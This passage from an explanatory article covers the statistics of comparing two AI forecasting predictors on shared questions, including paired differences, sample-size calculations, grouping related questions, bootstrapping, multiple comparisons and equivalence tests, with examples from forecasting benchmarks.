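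### Why the differences should be paired

Some questions are hard for every predictor. Pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison, as in this invented example with errors in percentage points:

| Question | Old version's error | New version's error | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1 |
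| Mean | 16 | 15 | 1 |

The errors range from 3 to 32 points. If the two columns came from different sets of questions, the standard error of the 1-point gain would be 7.6 points, and the gain would be indistinguishable from noise. But both columns cover the same questions, and the new version was at least as good on every one, so the standard error of the mean paired difference is only 0.3 points.

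Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error with realistic numbers too. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares AI agents' forecasts with prediction-market prices. The paper reports a simulation of 50 rounds of seven yes/no questions. The Brier scores of the best simulated agent and of the market each had a standard error of about 0.010, which would give their difference a standard error of 0.014 without pairing. Pairing reduced it to 0.0036. Matching that precision without pairing would take about 16 times as many questions.

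Readers of a published table often can't calculate the standard error of the difference between two predictors, because they see only each predictor's own standard error. Lu reports a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, with a standard error of 0.010, and 0.154 for GPT-4.1, with a standard error of 0.014. If the models' scores on individual questions were uncorrelated, the difference of 0.019 would have a standard error of 0.017, and chance could easily explain it. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 instead, the standard error would be 0.0085, and the difference would be more than twice that. Miller therefore asks researchers to publish the paired differences, or at least the correlation.

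### From 0.20 to 0.18 on 100 questions

The team's gain was 0.02. Assume that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is then

0.15 / √100 = 0.015,

and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.009 to 0.049. The result is inconclusive, because the search tool could have made the forecasts slightly worse or improved them by more than twice the measured amount.

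Before a test, the team can calculate how many questions it needs. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gain of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (gain)².

The number of questions needed to detect a gain is about ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / gain)², where SD is the standard deviation of the per-question difference between the two predictors' scores. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a gain of 0.02, the test needs about 440 questions. With only 100, it would detect a true gain of 0.02 about 27% of the time.

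Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published a similar calculation, also with a standard deviation of 0.15. They tested only for an improvement, and this one-sided test needs fewer questions. The last column uses the two-sided formula above.

| True gain in Brier score | Questions, one-sided test | Questions, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 348 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | about 1,770 |
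| 0.005 | 5,567 | about 7,060 |

Halving the gain requires four times as many questions. This is a serious problem for comparisons of good predictors, because the gains still available to them are small. In the simulation, three agents had some knowledge of the events' true probabilities and beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005. None of these gains was significant after about 350 forecasts. (The agents have the names of real language models, but the results say nothing about those models.)

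### Where the standard deviation comes from

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also show how the standard deviation depends on the forecasts. If the old version says b, the new version says p, and the outcome is x, the paired difference is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

The forecasts b and p are fixed, so only the outcome x is random. If the event has probability q, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is 2 × |b − p| × √(q(1 − q)). The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 corresponds to even odds and forecasts 15 percentage points apart. If two predictors always agree, the standard deviation is zero, but the test can't show which is better.

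Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and the new version of a predictor forecasts 70% while the old one forecasts 60%. The expected gain in Brier score is 0.1² = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. Detecting the gain with 80% power takes about 660 questions, even though the new version always gives the exact probability and the old one is always 10 points off. In a real test, the improvement also differs from question to question, which makes the standard deviation larger.

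### How often the worse predictor wins

The better predictor can lose a short contest by chance. Bosse (2023), in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, simulated tournaments between a perfect forecaster and others whose forecasts contained random noise. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. A forecaster with twice as much noise won about 8% of them.

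The simulation used the logarithmic score, but a reader's comment on the post gives an example that also works for the Brier score. Suppose each event has a 45% chance of happening, one predictor always says 45%, and another always says 55%. The second predictor is worse, but it gets the better score whenever more than half of the events happen. The chance of this is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

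Bosse also applied a paired test to the simulated scores. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test gave a significant result less than half the time. The simulated questions were all independent, but real ones often aren't.

### Grouping related questions

If the search tool helps with one question about a benchmark, it will probably help with other questions about the same benchmark. Treating these as separate pieces of evidence makes the standard error too small. The usual correction is to put related questions into groups and calculate

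standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²) / n,

where each deviation is a question's paired difference minus the average difference. Suppose that two questions about one benchmark both have a deviation of 0.1. In separate groups they contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the sum, but together they contribute 0.2² = 0.04. If one deviation were 0.1 and the other −0.1, they would cancel.

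The effect can be large even with small groups. Suppose the team's 100 questions cover 20 benchmarks, with five questions each, and that differences within a benchmark have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5, from 0.015 to 0.022. The number of questions needed for 80% power rises from about 440 to about 970.

Questions can share a paper, a benchmark, a target model or a news event, and questions whose differences move together for such a reason should go in the same group. But the method needs a fair number of groups. EvalCast has only two target models, so however many records it contains, it can't show whether a predictor that does better on those two would also do better on a third.

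A study by Zhao and colleagues shows how much grouping can matter. They trained a small language model many times, with and without a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. Two predictors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were given the results from that first part and a description of each run, and predicted which run in each pair would end with the lower loss. Both were right on all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead after the first 20% was right for only 46% of pairs.

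The runs in the 36 pairs came from only six training seeds, and the researchers treated each seed as one observation. Both predictors beat the simple rule in all six seeds. If each seed were a coin flip, the probability of a six-out-of-six result in either direction would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%. This is evidence of a real advantage, but it is far weaker than it would be if the 36 pairs were independent, in which case a perfect record would have a chance of about one in 69 billion.

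### The bootstrap and the Diebold–Mariano test

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. With 100 questions, the team would draw 100 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some would appear several times and others not at all. It would calculate the average paired difference, repeat this thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Each time a question is drawn, both versions' scores on it must be included. If questions are related, the team should draw whole groups of related questions instead of individual ones.

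Zhao and colleagues grouped training runs this way for their main intervals. Some runs continue or branch off from others and so share part of their history. The researchers kept such runs together whenever they drew a new sample.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap is useful for more complicated scores. For example, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) calculated an overall score by averaging two Brier scores, one for market questions and one for questions from databases, and bootstrapped the difference between each model and the best forecaster.

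The Diebold–Mariano test (1995) is a paired test for forecasts made in sequence, such as monthly forecasts of a benchmark's record. An unexpected jump can make one predictor worse for several months in a row, so differences in neighboring months are often correlated. The test divides the average paired difference by a standard error that accounts for this correlation. For example, if each month's difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the next month's and none with later ones, the standard error over a long series is about 26% larger than if the differences were uncorrelated. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, warn that tests of this kind are reliable only with large samples, and that the result can depend strongly on how the standard error is estimated.

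### EvalCast's gain from search

Park and colleagues tested a search tool on 79 results from 52 newly released papers. GPT-5's MAE was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, a gain of 0.9. They reported the two averages without an interval for the difference.

This calculation assumes that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. If all 79 records were independent, the standard error would be 10 / √79, or 1.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from −1.3 to 3.1 points. The standard error is probably higher because some papers supplied several records. If each paper's records together were only as informative as one record, it would be about 10 / √52, or 1.4 points. Either way, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 970 independent records.

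The correlation between forecasts and results also improved, from 0.74 to 0.78. This is weak evidence of a real gain, because both measures use the same 79 records and a few lucky forecasts could improve both.

A larger test, apparently on the 767 older records, gives somewhat better evidence. With the researchers' own search tool, GPT-5's MAE fell from 14.7 to 14.0, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. Under the same assumed standard deviation, the standard error is at least 0.36, so GPT-5's gain is just under two standard errors and Qwen3's loss is more than three. GPT-5 made about three searches per record, and Qwen3 made about one. Search probably helps GPT-5 a little, but these results give no reason to expect that it helps every predictor.

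### Repeating the run

More runs reduce the noise from randomness in the predictor's answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. If a third of the variance in the team's paired differences comes from randomness in the answers, running each version five times would reduce the standard error from 0.015 to 0.0128, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 0.0122. Miller advises repeating runs until the noise from this randomness is small compared with the variation between questions.

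If a predictor will be used once per question, it should be scored by averaging the scores of separate runs, not by scoring their average forecast. If two runs give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the average forecast of 70% scores a better 0.09. The Brier score of the average forecast is never worse than the average of the separate scores. So if the new version of a predictor averages five forecasts and the old one makes only one, the averaging may explain the whole gain.

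Repeated runs of one fine-tuned predictor are not enough to establish a real gain, because they all share one training seed. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error for a single trained copy can't fall below 0.01, even with unlimited questions. Training four copies with different seeds would halve this limit. Zhao and colleagues trained their own forecasting models with three seeds and showed the full range of the results. This is a useful check, but three seeds are too few for a precise interval.

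### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose the team tried ten new prompts, none of them better than the old one, and each paired difference has a standard error of 0.015. If the ten differences are independent, the best-scoring prompt will seem to improve the Brier score by 0.023 on average, which is more than the gain from 0.20 to 0.18. About 22% of the time, at least one of the prompts would show a significant improvement at the 5% level.

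The safest remedy is to choose a prompt on one set of questions and measure its gain on another. If there are too few questions for that, the team can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of prompts it tried, so with ten prompts, each has to meet a 0.5% threshold.

Public contests have the same problem. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows that in a simple model of a 100-question tournament, the winner is unlikely to be one of the best forecasters. Bosse's simulation suggests why. Over 50 questions, the perfect forecaster beat a moderately noisy rival 76% of the time. It would beat ten such rivals only about 6% of the time (0.76¹⁰) if the results were independent. Paleka and colleagues add that the top language model on a leaderboard is probably overrated, since overconfidence gives a predictor a better chance of an extreme score.

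Zhao and colleagues also gave two language models extra tools and compared them with the same models answering in a single step. Testing both models with two sets of tools on three kinds of training runs gave 12 comparisons. On fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5's skill score rose by 0.09 with access to files and Python (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14) and by 0.11 when it could also search (0.05 to 0.17). If the estimates are normally distributed, both gains are about 3.5 standard errors above zero and would remain significant after dividing the 5% significance threshold by 12 to account for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the same tools, so the benefit seems to depend on the model.

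### Fixing the score and the stopping point in advance

Choosing among scores creates the same bias as choosing among prompts. A team that calculates MAE, Brier score, CRPS and rank correlation has four chances to find an improvement. It should name one main score before the test and present the others as secondary. In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, Metaculus similarly says that forecasting platforms should ideally commit in advance to a consistent way of comparing track records. Zhao and colleagues fixed three of their four test sets before evaluating any model and recorded a digital fingerprint of each so that later changes would be detectable.

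The team also needs to decide when to stop collecting results. Forecast questions settle one by one, and testing after each one and announcing a gain as soon as it is significant produces more false alarms. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, this raised the false-alarm rate of standard tests from 5% to as much as 15%.

An alternative test allows checking the results at any time. It works like a series of bets on the new version, starting with a stake of 1. If the old version says 50% and the new one says 70%, the new version has the better expected Brier score only if the true probability is above 60%. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 0.7 / 0.6, or 1.17, if the event happens and by 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, if it doesn't. If the old version is at least as good on every question, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This test has lower power, so detecting a real gain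 usually takes more questions.

### A gain on only one score

A real gain can be limited to one quality of a predictor. For example, a prompt that makes an overconfident predictor more cautious can improve its calibration, and therefore its Brier score, without changing its point forecasts or their MAE.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score can help identify what changed. On a shared set of questions, the gain equals the increase in resolution plus the reduction in calibration error. One agent in the Foresight Arena simulation beat the market by 0.0034, of which 0.0028 came from lower calibration error and 0.0006 from better resolution.

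The same numeric forecasts can also rank differently by squared error than by absolute error. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one system ranked first on wind data by mean squared error and third by mean absolute error.

Often, though, the two metrics only appear to disagree. Suppose the search tool improves the Brier score by 0.03 (standard error 0.012) and MAE by 1.0 point (standard error 0.6). The 95% intervals are 0.006 to 0.054 for the Brier score and −0.2 to 2.2 points for MAE. Only the Brier gain is significant, but the MAE interval includes improvements of 2 points, so the data don't show that search helped with probabilities but not percentages. To find out, the team would need a more precise estimate of the change in MAE, preferably from new questions.

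### Why "not significant" does not mean "no gain"

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test was too small. The team's interval of −0.009 to 0.049 includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 0.04, which would be a fifth of the old score, so this result is not a good reason to drop the search tool.

Small tests also exaggerate the gains they do detect. With a standard error of 0.015, only a measured gain above 0.029 is significant. If the true gain is 0.02, every significant result will overstate it by more than 45%. Very large tests can detect gains too small to matter. With 10,000 independent questions and the same standard deviation, an improvement of 0.003 would be significant.

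Showing that a change makes no important difference requires an equivalence test. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2022), in *Logistic Regression Equivalence*, recommend such tests for comparing statistical models, including by their Brier scores. They point out that under an ordinary test, researchers who want to find no difference benefit from small samples and imprecise measurements. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as some tolerance and requires evidence that it is smaller. Researchers have to choose the tolerance before collecting data.

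A simple equivalence test checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance. If the team regards differences in Brier score below 0.01 as unimportant, its 100 questions can't establish equivalence, because the interval extends 0.025 on each side of the estimate. Even if the two versions had identical average scores, the team would need about 610 independent questions to show that the true difference is smaller than 0.01.
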